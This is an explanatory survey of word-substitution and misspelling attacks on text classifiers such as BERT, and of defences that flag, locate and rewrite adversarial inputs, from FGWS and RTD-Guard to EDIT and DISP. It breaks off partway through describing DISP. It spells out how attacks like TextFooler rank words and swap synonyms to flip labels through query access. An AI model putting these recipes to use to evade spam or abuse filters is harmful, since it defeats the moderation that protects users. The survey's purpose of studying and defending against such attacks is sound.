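# Detecting and transforming adversarial text before classification

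## What is adversarial text, and what does it mean to convert it back?

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered slightly so that a text classifier gives it the wrong label, while a human reader should still understand it as before. Text classifiers sort writing into categories, such as spam or ordinary mail, abusive or acceptable comments, and favourable or hostile reviews. When the label decides what happens to a message, some senders have a reason to look for wordings that change it. One family of defences modifies the incoming text and leaves the classifier under attack (the victim classifier) unchanged. Software flags a suspicious input, converts it back towards ordinary wording, and passes the result to the classifier.

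A classifier usually returns a label along with a confidence value for every category. The values add up to 1, and the category with the highest value becomes the label. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial service that returns values for positive, neutral and negative when given a review. Anyone who can submit text and read these values can see how far a change of wording moves the classifier towards another label, even when the label stays the same. Most of the attacks discussed here need only this access. They work in what researchers call the black-box setting, where the attacker can only send queries and doesn't know the model's structure or parameters. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, consider this setting more realistic because companies tend to run their models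 on cloud servers and let users reach them only through an interface for programs (an API).

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of adversarial text. A sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After an attacker changes "perfect" to "spotless", the same classifier labels the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.

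### How an attack finds its words

Researchers usually state two requirements for adversarial text. Given a text x with true label y, the classifier F must misclassify the altered version x′, F(x′) ≠ y, and x′ must stay close in meaning to x, Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε. Sim is a similarity score, and ε is a threshold that the attacker chooses. A word-substitution attack searches for such an x′ by replacing some words with synonyms, contextually likely words or misspellings. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a two-step search that finds an important position in the text, then changes the word there to increase the classifier's error as much as possible.

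TextFooler, the attack that produced the "spotless" example, follows this outline closely. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first rank the words by influence. They delete each word in turn, submit the shortened text and note how far the confidence in the true label falls:

importance of word w = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

Here F_y is the classifier's confidence in label y. If deleting a word flips the label, the formula also adds the rise in confidence for the new label, which gives that word a higher score. The attack skips function words such as "the", starts with the highest-scoring word that remains, and gathers up to 50 near-synonyms. It drops any candidate that has a different part of speech or that changes the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate sentence-similarity model. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack picks the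 one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

This simple procedure cut the accuracy of Jin and colleagues' BERT classifier from 94.2% to 12.5% on news items and from 90.9% to 13.6% on long film reviews. The attack changed 22% of the words in the news items, using an average of 357 queries per text, and about 6% of the words in the film reviews, using an average of 1,134. In single-sentence reviews of around 20 words, it changed about one word in six, or roughly three words per sentence.

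### Five attacks and four datasets

Most of the evidence on these defences comes from the same handful of attacks:

- TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, which it finds by their closeness in a numerical map of word meanings (a word embedding).
- PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and swaps names for other names of the same type. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, turned one positive review negative by changing "funny" to "laughable".
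- BAE hides a word, or opens a gap beside it, and fills the space with a word that suits the context. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, use BERT for this as a masked language model, that is, a model whose training consists of predicting hidden words.
- DeepWordBug, the attack of Gao and colleagues, misspells influential words by swapping, substituting, deleting or inserting letters, so that "artist" becomes "artsit" or "artst".
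- TextBugger mixes misspellings with word replacement. Its versions of "foolish" include "f oolish", "fo0lish" and "silly".

Misspellings work because many classifiers have a fixed dictionary and treat every string outside it as the same "unknown" word. Swapping one letter can therefore have the same effect as deleting the word, though a human hardly notices the change. Ren and colleagues avoided misspellings, reasoning that a spell checker in front of the classifier could easily remove them. Such a spell checker would be one of the simplest conversion defences.

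The requirement that the meaning stay the same is weaker in practice because a similarity model enforces it, not a human reader. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that for "the food was good", BERT may well propose "bad" in place of "good", which is why BAE filters the proposals afterwards. The filter is imperfect. When Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to judge the sentiment of texts from three datasets, their answers matched the true label for 90 to 96% of the originals but only 79 to 85% of the versions altered by BAE or TextFooler. TextBugger reports a better figure for its own attack, with readers correctly recognising 94.9% of the altered texts. Some of the adversarial texts in these experiments have probably changed in meaning, and it is no longer obvious that a defence should restore their original labels.

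Four datasets also recur. The lengths below are the median word counts that *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) gives for its benchmark.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | Positive, negative | 16 words |
| AG News | News items | World, sports, business, science and technology | 44 words |
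| Yelp | Restaurant reviews | Positive, negative | 152 words |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews | Positive, negative | 161 words |

Other papers report somewhat different lengths, partly because they use averages. Jin and colleagues put the average IMDB review at 215 words. The order of magnitude matters more than the exact figure, because a sentence as short as those in SST-2 gives a defence very little context for working out that one word does not belong.

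### Flag, locate, replace, classify

A full conversion defence has four steps. *Alert-ME* (Sabir, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents a system called EDIT, which performs detection, identification and transformation before the victim classifier labels the result. Such a system might receive, for example, the text "Spotless performance by the actor".

First, a detector checks whether the text is adversarial. If it doesn't flag the text, the classifier's original label stands, which in this case is wrong. If it does, the system has to locate the perturbed word, meaning the word that the attacker changed. Here that word is "spotless", though the system could wrongly pick "performance". Next, the system searches for a replacement. "Perfect" would restore the original sentence, but the system has no record of the original and doesn't need to recover it. "Flawless" would work just as well if the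 classifier labeled the resulting sentence correctly. Finally, the classifier labels the new sentence. If the replacement was "perfect", the label is positive, with 99% confidence.

Some defences merge the middle steps and rewrite the whole sentence without first singling out any word. *TextShield* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact notation that fits both kinds of defence. If the detector judges the input X clean (unaltered by any attacker), the answer is F(X). If it flags X, a corrector turns X into X′ and the answer is F(X′).

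An operator could also stop after the first step and reject whatever the detector flags. Yoo and colleagues defend this "discard-rather-than-correct" strategy for companies that classify reviews to learn what their customers think. Correcting the label of an attacker's review would only contaminate the sample, since the attacker's opinion is of no interest to the company. In a mail filter or a comment section, however, each message needs a decision, and a flagged message may come from an innocent writer. Shen and colleagues regard the lack of a correct answer for flagged text as the main weakness of defences that only detect.

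Always-on rewriting uses no detector. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) pass every input through a language model trained to undo an attacker's changes and copy clean text unchanged. This removes the need for a flagging threshold but exposes every clean text to some risk of a harmful edit. Retraining instead changes the classifier and leaves the input alone. In adversarial training, for instance, the operator trains the classifier on adversarial examples or worst-case perturbations.

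Retraining requires the operator to own the classifier. Many operators rent one through an API and cannot alter it, which Gupta and colleagues give as a reason for putting the protection in a separate component. This argument holds for defences that need only the text and perhaps the returned confidence values, but not for every system of this type. TextShield calculates gradients, which show how sensitive the output is to each word, and EDIT uses the model's attention weights, so both need access to the internals of the victim classifier or a close copy. Conversion also lets a legitimate user whose text looks odd get an answer instead of a refusal, however the detector works. If conversion fails, EDIT alerts a human analyst.

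### What the figures measure

Six measures appear throughout the literature.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Texts that the whole system labels correctly | All clean texts in the test |
| Attack success rate | Texts for which the attack finds a version that gets the wrong label | All texts that the attack attempts |
| Accuracy under attack | Texts that still get the right label once the attack has run | Varies between papers |
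| False positive rate | Clean texts that the detector flags | All clean texts |
| False negative rate | Adversarial texts that the detector lets through | All adversarial texts |
| Transformation accuracy | Flagged texts that get their true label after transformation | All flagged texts |

Accuracy under attack needs the most care because papers define it differently. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, an undefended BERT classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News, TextFooler succeeds on 79.6% of the texts it attempts, and accuracy under attack is 19.1%. An attack normally skips texts that the classifier already gets wrong, so accuracy under attack is roughly clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 94.5% × 0.204, or about 19%. Gupta and colleagues define "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the attack success rate, which would give 20.4% here. The difference is small when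 clean accuracy is high and grows as clean accuracy falls. With a clean accuracy of 80% and an attack that succeeds half the time, the first definition gives 40% and the second 50%.

The two error rates of a detector come as a pair. Most detectors calculate a score and compare it with a threshold, and a threshold that catches more adversarial text also flags more clean text. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at which someone measured it. Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10% throughout and report the true positive rate at that setting, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. (Their written definition of the true positive rate actually describes precision, the share of flagged texts that really are adversarial, but the numbers in their results agree with the usual meaning.)

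Transformation accuracy covers only the texts that the detector has flagged. Sabir and colleagues calculate it as N_c/N_det, where N_det is the number of texts that the detector flags and N_c is the number of those that then move from the adversarial label to the true one. Adversarial texts that the detector misses are not counted in either number. EDIT reaches about 91% on this measure, and its detector misses between 3.6% and 13.6% of adversarial texts, depending on the dataset and classifier. If the missed texts all keep their wrong labels, roughly 79 to 88 of every 100 adversarial texts end up with the right one, which is still a good result but lower than 91%.

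### Stored texts and live attacks

Researchers can test a defence against an attack in two ways, which measure different things. In a stored-set test, they run the attack beforehand against the undefended classifier, keep the texts that fooled it and later feed them to the defence. They do this mainly to save time. Yoo and colleagues needed up to 44 hours to produce adversarial versions of 5,000 IMDB reviews with a stricter variant of TextFooler. They therefore published a collection that covers four attacks, four datasets and four classifiers, so that others could compare detectors on the same texts. Sabir and colleagues tested EDIT's conversion the same way, on 200 existing adversarial texts for each of seven attacks.

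A live test runs the attack against the complete system, including the defence. In the stored version of the earlier example, the defence only has to handle "spotless". In the live version, the attacker submits "spotless", sees that the system still outputs "positive", and keeps trying other synonyms or changing other words until something fools the system or the options run out. Stored texts were not chosen to defeat the defence, so a defence can score high on a stored set and much lower in a live test.

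The results of live tests depend on how much freedom the attacker has. Gupta and colleagues allow unlimited queries. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues cap queries at 50 times the number of words in the text, allow changes to at most 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB, and require a similarity score of at least 0.84. Such choices, together with differences in synonym lists, test samples and definitions, affect the results even without a defence. For TextFooler against an ordinary BERT classifier on AG News, Jin and colleagues report an accuracy of 12.5%, Li and colleagues 19.1% and Gupta and colleagues 18.2%. A difference of a few points between defences from different papers may therefore reflect only the set-up.

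A live attack is also not necessarily adaptive. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the search around it. When Gupta and colleagues ran TextFooler against their rewriter, the attack responded to the returned confidence values but followed the same recipe it would have used against a classifier with no defence.

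## How does a defence decide that a text is suspicious?

A detector doesn't have the original text for comparison, so it checks for side effects of the attack. An attacker often has to use an unusual word to find a synonym that flips the label. The new label also tends to be easy to change, because many attacks stop as soon as the label flips, leaving the text just past the boundary between two categories. Most detectors measure one of these side effects.

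### Words that are rare or out of place

The simplest signal is word rarity. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often replaced words and their substitutes occurred in the victim classifier's training data. In PWWS attacks on IMDB reviews, the replaced words had a mean log frequency of 6.9 (roughly 1,000 occurrences), and their substitutes had a mean of 4.4 (roughly 80). Excluding substitutes that never occurred in the training data raised the substitutes' mean only to 5.0 (about 150).

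Their detector, frequency-guided word substitutions (FGWS), finds every word whose log frequency is below a cut-off δ. It collects that word's synonyms from WordNet and its neighbours in a word embedding, and puts the most frequent candidate in its place if that candidate is more common. The classifier then labels both versions, and FGWS flags the text if

f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ

X is the submitted text, X′ is the same text with its rare words replaced by more common ones, y is the label of X, and f(·)_y is the classifier's confidence in that label. The defence flags a text containing rare words only if replacing them lowers this confidence.

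In one example, the PWWS attack replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, with 56.3% confidence. The FGWS defence happened to restore both original words, and the label returned to positive with 99.9% confidence.

Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that FGWS would flag at most 10% of clean validation texts. The false positive rate on the test texts was 9.3% for IMDB and 11.4% for SST-2. At those rates, FGWS caught 76.4% of the PWWS texts for IMDB and 65.6% for SST-2. An earlier detector called DISP, which uses BERT to spot perturbed words, caught 66.2% and 59.6% at similar false positive rates. An attack could evade FGWS by choosing common words.

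*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) looks for words that are wrong for their sentence, even if they are common words. It uses the discriminator from a language model called ELECTRA. During ELECTRA's training, one network replaces some words with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator, a second network, learns to tell which words are replacements. This task is called replaced-token detection. A word-substitution attack also replaces words with plausible alternatives, so *RTD-Guard* uses the discriminator without further training.

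RTD-Guard masks the five tokens (words or parts of words) that the discriminator rates most likely to be replacements. It then compares the classifier's confidence in the submitted text's label before and after masking:

S = (f(x)_c − f(x_masked)_c)²

The default threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a shift of 30 percentage points. In one news item, an attack replaced "fraud squad chief" with "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed its label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. After masking, the classifier returned to science and technology with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 50 points, giving a score of 0.25 or more.

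Identifying the suspicious tokens seems to matter more than how the defence then changes them. When Zhu and colleagues deleted the tokens or replaced them using a language model, detection on AG News stayed within a few points of the version that masked them. The method needs a discriminator trained for the language of the text, and they do not expect the current one to work reliably on multilingual input.

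### Labels that change too easily

Other detectors disturb the whole text and watch how firmly the label holds. Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!*, remove one word at a time and look at the logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into confidence values. They call their measure word-level differential reaction (WDR):

WDR(x_i) = f(x without x_i)_y* − max f(x without x_i)_y, over all labels y ≠ y*

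Here, y* is the label the classifier gave to the full text. The result is positive if y* still scores highest after word x_i is removed, and negative if another label scores higher.

In one example, an attack changed "worst trash" to "tough trash" and "sick joke" to "silly joke" in a hostile film review, and the classifier then labelled it positive. Removing "tough" gives a score of −3.64 and removing "silly" gives −2.75, where a score below zero means that the label flips, so either removal restores the negative label. Removing "worst", the most influential word in the original review, still leaves a score of 3.43, so the label holds. Several words usually support the label of a genuine review, whereas the false label depends on the few that the attacker changed.

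This does not hold for every clean text, so WDR has no fixed cut-off. Mosca and colleagues sort the scores of all the words and feed the list to XGBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. They trained it on 1,500 clean IMDB reviews and 1,500 adversarial ones generated with PWWS. They report results mainly as F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (also called the true positive rate). WDR reached an F1 of 92.1% on new texts of the same kind.

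Without retraining, the same detector scored 94.2% against TextFooler on IMDB and 95.9% against TextFooler on Yelp with a different classifier, so the pattern it had learned was evidently not specific to PWWS. On the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews, however, its F1 against PWWS fell to 74.1%, below the 78.9% of FGWS. A likely reason is that one ordinary word can decide the label of a short clean review, which makes it look as fragile as an adversarial one.

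Deleting words produces broken sentences, and a classifier may react to the damage itself. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, avoid this by refilling each gap. Their detector, MLMD, hides every word in turn and has RoBERTa, a masked language model related to BERT, propose three words for the gap. A text of n words thus gives 3n new versions, and the score is the share of them that keep the original label:

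S(x) = (refilled versions with the same label as x) / 3n

Clean texts score close to 1, and adversarial texts score lower. Zhang and colleagues explain this with the "off-manifold" conjecture that adversarial texts lie outside the region normal language occupies. A masked language model has learned from normal language, so its proposals move an adversarial text back into that region and leave a clean text where it was. The experiments support the detector more than this explanation, because any text whose label changes easily would show the same pattern.

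On AG News with a BERT classifier, MLMD correctly labelled between 93.8% and 98.3% of texts as clean or adversarial, depending on the attack, compared with between 90.7% and 97.0% for WDR. MLMD did better by the widest margin on DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, while WDR was slightly better on PWWS.

Randomized substitution and vote (RS&V) changes many words at once. In *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, Wang, Xiong and He (2021) observe that an attack chooses substitutes that rely on one another, so random changes should disrupt their combined effect. In a preliminary experiment, they replaced 40% of the words in news items with an "unknown" marker. The classifier still labelled over 90% of the clean texts correctly, and half of the adversarial texts regained their true label.

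RS&V uses random synonyms instead of the marker, because they preserve more of the meaning. It makes 25 copies of the input and replaces 60% of the words in each (80% for the longer IMDB reviews), leaving the most common words alone. It then adds up the logits of all the copies and flags the text if the winning label differs from the original one:

argmax Σ f(x_i) ≠ argmax f(x)

When TextFooler attacked a BERT classifier, RS&V reached an F1 of 96.2% on AG News and 97.2% on IMDB, compared with 91.5% and 93.2% for FGWS. The vote also supplies a new label, so the method detects and corrects in one step. Accuracy on clean text changed very little, from 94.9% to 94.6% on AG News and from 91.9% to 92.1% on IMDB.

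### An unusual position inside the classifier

Robust density estimation (RDE), the detector that Yoo and colleagues published with their benchmark, leaves the text as it is and examines the classifier's last hidden layer. BERT represents each text there as a vector z of 768 numbers. Texts from the same category form a cloud of such vectors, and RDE describes each cloud k as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k:

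p(z | k) ∝ exp(−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k))

A text counts as adversarial if its vector has a low density. The reasoning is that an attack tends to push a text into a region that contains few of the classifier's training texts.

Σ_k is hard to estimate. In 768 dimensions, the training texts hardly vary along some directions, so inverting the matrix magnifies tiny errors there. Yoo and colleagues first reduce the dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, which keeps the directions that explain most of the variation. They then estimate the Gaussian from the most compact subset of training texts, so that a few outliers don't distort it. RDE needs no adversarial text at any stage. In their tests, it had the best AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text gets a more suspicious score than a randomly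 chosen clean one.

These six detectors differ a good deal in the access they need and in how often they run the classifier. The last column below is worked out from each detector's rules for a 44-word news item.

| Detector | What it needs from the classifier | Trained on adversarial text | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | Confidence values, word counts from the training data | No | 2 |
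| RTD-Guard | Confidence values | No | 2 |
| WDR | Logits | Yes | 45 |
| MLMD | Labels | No | 133 |
| RS&V | Logits | No | 26 |
| RDE | Last hidden layer, training texts | No | 1 |

FGWS and MLMD need no adversarial texts for training, but they use them to set a threshold. The number of model runs affects how long detection takes. When Zhu and colleagues timed several detectors on 2,444 news items, WDR took 384 seconds, RDE 64 and RTD-Guard 35.

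### The detectors of TextShield and EDIT

TextShield and EDIT detect suspicious texts using measures of word importance, which also help to locate the perturbed words. They then convert the texts they flag. Both need adversarial texts for training.

Shen and colleagues build TextShield's detector on saliency, which measures how strongly the confidence in a label responds to a small change in a word's embedding. For word w_i and label y_j, it is the derivative ∂F_yj(X)/∂w_i. They show that if an attacker follows the classifier's gradients, the words with the highest saliency change the most, so an adversarial text should have a recognisable pattern of saliency. However, the derivation treats words as continuous quantities, while TextFooler and PWWS swap whole words without using gradients. The derivation therefore motivates the design, but experiments have to show whether the detector works.

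TextShield calculates saliency in four ways:

- The vanilla gradient is the derivative itself.
- Guided backpropagation keeps only positive gradients, which support the predicted label.
- Layerwise relevance propagation compares the input with a neutral reference input, which avoids cases where guided backpropagation gives zero everywhere.
- Integrated gradients add up the derivative along a path from an all-zero embedding to the word's real embedding.

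Each of the four methods produces one importance value per word. A separate LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences step by step, takes the values from each method and predicts whether the text is adversarial. A linear layer combines the four predictions into the final decision.

Shen and colleagues trained their detector on 2,000 successful adversarial texts per class, drawn equally from several attacks, and the same amount of clean text. They always left out the attack they were about to test. For example, to test against a genetic attack, they trained on PWWS, TextFooler and an improved version of the genetic attack. This is fairer than training and testing on the same attack, though all the attacks replace words with synonyms. They report that the detector outperforms earlier ones. Sabir and colleagues wanted to compare it with their own but could not find the code needed to reproduce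 it.

EDIT, which Sabir and colleagues first posted in July 2023 under the name IT-DT and later revised as *Alert-ME*, takes its importance values from attention. In BERT and similar models, attention weights determine how much each word contributes to the representation of every other word. For each layer l, EDIT takes the attention weights A_l and their gradients ∇A_l, meaning the effect of each weight on the predicted label. It then builds two maps:

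attention map = Σ_l mean over heads of (A_l × ∇A_l)⁺

gradient map = Σ_l mean over heads of (∇A_l)⁺

The heads are parallel attention calculations within a layer, the multiplication is element by element, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The paper calls the second map "integrated gradients", but TextShield uses that term for a different, path-based calculation.

EDIT summarises the values in these maps with statistics such as the mean, variance, skewness and entropy, rather than passing the maps directly to a neural network. It does the same for how often the text's words appear in the training data, an idea taken from FGWS, and for the words with unusually high attention values. A boosted-tree classifier of the kind used in WDR then decides whether the text is adversarial. Calculating these features took 0.05 to 0.15 seconds per text, compared with 4 to 8 seconds for WDR.

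The features separate clean texts from adversarial ones. Sabir and colleagues compared the feature values using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. It was at most 0.22 between clean training texts and clean test texts, but ranged from 1.3 to 4.1 between clean test texts and adversarial texts.

Zhu and colleagues object in general to using gradients as a signal because, once an attack has succeeded, the gradients show which words matter for the wrong label. In a clean text, they pick out the words that carry the meaning. GradMask, a detector that masks the words with the largest gradients, loses accuracy on clean text as it masks more of them, while RTD-Guard remains stable. The objection applies less directly to EDIT and TextShield, which learn to detect attacks from the whole pattern of word importance rather than by masking the top words.

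### How often EDIT's detector is wrong

Sabir and colleagues compared EDIT with WDR, RDE, MLMD and SHAP, a detector that uses Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the words that contributed to it. Each cell below gives the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, in per cent.

| Dataset, classifier | EDIT | WDR | SHAP | RDE | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, BERT | 14.0 / 9.5 | 14.0 / 10.5 | 16.0 / 27.9 | 10.0 / 34.2 | 9.1 / 62.5 |
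| AG News, RoBERTa | 16.5 / 11.9 | 18.5 / 14.4 | 14.5 / 37.3 | 10.0 / 38.6 | 8.2 / 65.7 |
| IMDB, BERT | 13.0 / 5.5 | 15.0 / 9.5 | 30.5 / 23.4 | 9.5 / 17.6 | 12.8 / 55.6 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 17.5 / 7.5 | 14.5 / 5.5 | 31.5 / 40.2 | 9.5 / 10.7 | 10.5 / 47.5 |
| SST-2, BERT | 13.5 / 8.5 | 19.5 / 15.9 | 29.5 / 13.9 | 8.0 / 99.8 | 39.3 / 23.6 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 13.5 / 9.6 | 22.0 / 15.0 | 33.5 / 26.0 | 5.0 / 99.9 | 1.7 / 97.4 |
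| Yelp, BERT | 8.0 / 5.5 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 35.0 / 30.5 | 10.0 / 31.5 | 10.9 / 52.5 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 8.0 / 2.8 | 10.5 / 7.7 | 20.0 / 40.7 | 10.0 / 56.3 | 9.4 / 54.9 |

EDIT wrongly flagged between 8% and 17.5% of clean texts and missed between about 3% and 12% of adversarial ones. Only WDR came close. EDIT did at least as well as WDR on both error rates in seven of the eight settings, and WDR did better in the eighth, IMDB with RoBERTa. When both kinds of error count equally, EDIT's accuracy was 89.7% and WDR's was 87.0%.

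The other columns are less reliable. RDE misses almost every adversarial text on SST-2 while flagging 8% of the clean ones with BERT. Flagging texts at random at that rate would have caught 8% of the adversarial ones, so the result points to a fault in the rerun, perhaps a reversed score. MLMD also does far worse here than in its own paper. Its median accuracy against DeepWordBug is 53.5% in the comparison by Sabir and colleagues, whereas Zhang and colleagues report over 93% for the same attack on both AG News and IMDB with BERT. The claim that EDIT is 1.22 times as accurate as its four rivals therefore depends heavily on weak reruns, and its lead of under three points over WDR is a better measure of its advantage.

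*Alert-ME* also reports much lower false positive rates, from 0.6% to 5%. These come from tenfold cross-validation, which splits the training data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been tested. The false negative rates of 3.6% to 13.6% given earlier for EDIT come from the same procedure. The comparison table instead uses separate texts not used in training.

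The separate test is closer to deployment conditions. Cross-validation tests the detector on the same mixture of attacks it was trained on, and Sabir and colleagues used the cross-validation scores to choose the model and its settings, which tends to inflate those scores. Only the false positives rose in the separate test, while the share of missed attacks stayed about the same or fell slightly. The final detector seems to flag both clean and adversarial texts more readily, so a harder test cannot fully explain the rise in false positives.

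A further check in the same paper gives figures in between. With BERT, EDIT flagged 10.2% of 500 clean IMDB reviews and 4.0% of 500 clean AG News items, whereas the table gives 13% and 14%. The table's percentages suggest samples of about 200 clean texts, and at that size chance could shift a 14% rate by about five points either way. That could explain the difference on IMDB but probably not the one on AG News. A user can probably expect EDIT to flag between 4% and 18% of clean texts, depending on the texts.

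Even the separate test is easier than real traffic, because about half of its texts are adversarial. If only one message in 100 were adversarial and EDIT performed as it did on Yelp with BERT, it would catch about 95 of the 100 adversarial messages in a set of 10,000. It would also wrongly flag 792 of the 9,900 clean ones, or more than eight false alarms for every attack caught. The harm would depend on whether conversion preserved the labels of those clean texts. Yoo and colleagues point out that test sets also normally contain only successful attacks, whereas real traffic would include failed attempts, which contain odd words but are still classified correctly.

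### The attacks that are hardest to detect

EDIT's median accuracy is lowest on BAE (83.5%) and adjusted TextFooler (86.5%), the TextFooler variant with stricter limits on similarity. On PWWS, TextBugger, TextFooler and DeepWordBug, it is between 92.5% and 97.0%. The detector had trained on BAE, PWWS and DeepWordBug but not on the others, so unfamiliarity cannot explain why its accuracy is lowest on BAE. WDR does slightly better on BAE, at 85.0%.

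FGWS looks for rare words, but BAE picks words to suit their context, and these need not be rare. In tests by Mosca and colleagues, FGWS caught 82.7% of PWWS texts on IMDB but only 50.2% of BAE texts, and 18.5% on the short Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Measuring how improbable the whole text is under a language model works even less well. Using GPT-2 on AG News, Zhu and colleagues caught 69.5% of TextFooler texts but only 23.0% of BAE texts, at a false positive rate of 10%.

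Adjusted TextFooler is hard to detect because it rejects clumsier word substitutes, but this also makes it a weaker attack. It succeeded on only about 80 of 1,700 SST-2 texts, too few for Yoo and colleagues to include the attack on that dataset in their experiments.

RTD-Guard has the best results so far on both attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, with BERT as the classifier. The figures below are the percentages of adversarial AG News texts that each detector caught at a false positive rate of 10%.

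| Attack | FGWS | RDE | WDR | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82.4 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 97.5 |
| PWWS | 91.0 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 98.1 |
| BAE | 65.0 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| Adjusted TextFooler | 64.1 | 92.2 | 94.1 | 100 |

On IMDB and Yelp, RTD-Guard caught between 96.3% and 100% of adversarial texts. It had the best scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and attack, all except adjusted TextFooler on IMDB, where RDE and WDR were ahead. Its strength against BAE makes sense because BAE's replacements come from a masked language model, as do those in ELECTRA's training, so the discriminator was trained on almost exactly this kind of substitution.

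No test has compared RTD-Guard with EDIT directly, so these figures do not show that RTD-Guard would beat it. Zhu and colleagues also did not test misspellings or the short sentences of SST-2. Short text could be a problem for their rule, since masking five tokens in a 16-word sentence removes nearly a third of it, which may well change the label of a clean sentence too.

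## How does it find the changed words and choose replacements?

After a detector flags a text, a word-by-word defence has to decide which words to replace and what to replace them with. Misspellings are easier to repair than synonyms because most of the original letters are still there. A synonym is a correctly spelled word, so its spelling gives no clue to the word the attacker removed. Repair methods became more elaborate as researchers turned from misspellings to synonyms.

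### Recovering misspelled words

In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier. The system has no detector, so the recogniser processes every input and predicts the correct word at each position in the sentence.

Pruthi and colleagues use a small recurrent network that receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. In this form "beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical, so swapping two inner letters cannot change the prediction. A dropped, added or mistyped letter changes the count, and the network must then predict the word from the remaining letters and the rest of the sentence. They trained it on film reviews that they had corrupted themselves.

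The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and outputs "unknown" for any others, which an attacker can exploit. Pruthi and colleagues compared three ways of handling these unknown words. The defence can pass the word on as the sender typed it, replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or use a background model with a vocabulary of 78,000 words, trained on a larger collection of reviews.

They tested all three against an attacker who could make one or two letter edits per sentence and searched for the most damaging ones. With no defence, one edit cut the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%, and two cut it to 24.6%. All figures in the table are percentages.

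| Treatment of unknown words | Words recognised wrongly | Sensitivity | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass through | 10.2 | 30.3 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Neutral word | 10.6 | 11.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Background model | 6.9 | 14.7 | 73.0 | 67.5 |

The background model recognises words best, yet the neutral word gives the classifier slightly more protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which measures how many different inputs an attacker can still produce:

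sensitivity = average of (distinct inputs that reach the classifier / misspellings tried)

Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of a word. If the recogniser passes unknown words through, about 30 different inputs reach BERT, and any of them might flip the label. If it replaces unknown words with the neutral word, only about 11 reach it. However, in a task comparing two sentences, the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% because it replaced correctly spelled names.

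Misspellings remain hard to undo exactly. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a repair method that flags words that are rare or that a language model's tokeniser splits into unusually many pieces for their length. It then replaces each flagged word with the most frequent known word within two letter edits. This restored the original word in 67% to 70% of cases.

Spelling correction does little against synonyms. In *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran a spelling corrector on attacked SST-2 sentences. It caught 94% of the words with an inserted letter but only 16% of those that an attack had replaced with a near neighbour in a word embedding. On the longer IMDB reviews, it also changed many words the attack had not altered. In the test with inserted letters, only about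 4% of the words it changed were perturbed.

### Guessing the word from its context

Zhou and colleagues built DISP to handle both kinds of change. It works in three stages:

1. A discriminator decides for each word whether an attacker has changed it. BERT turns the word and its context into a vector, and a logistic regression on that vector returns yes or no.
2. An embedding estimator hides each flagged word, reads the two words on either side, and predicts the embedding of the missing word, a list of 300 numbers.
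3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the vocabulary word whose embedding lies closest to the prediction and puts it into the sentence.

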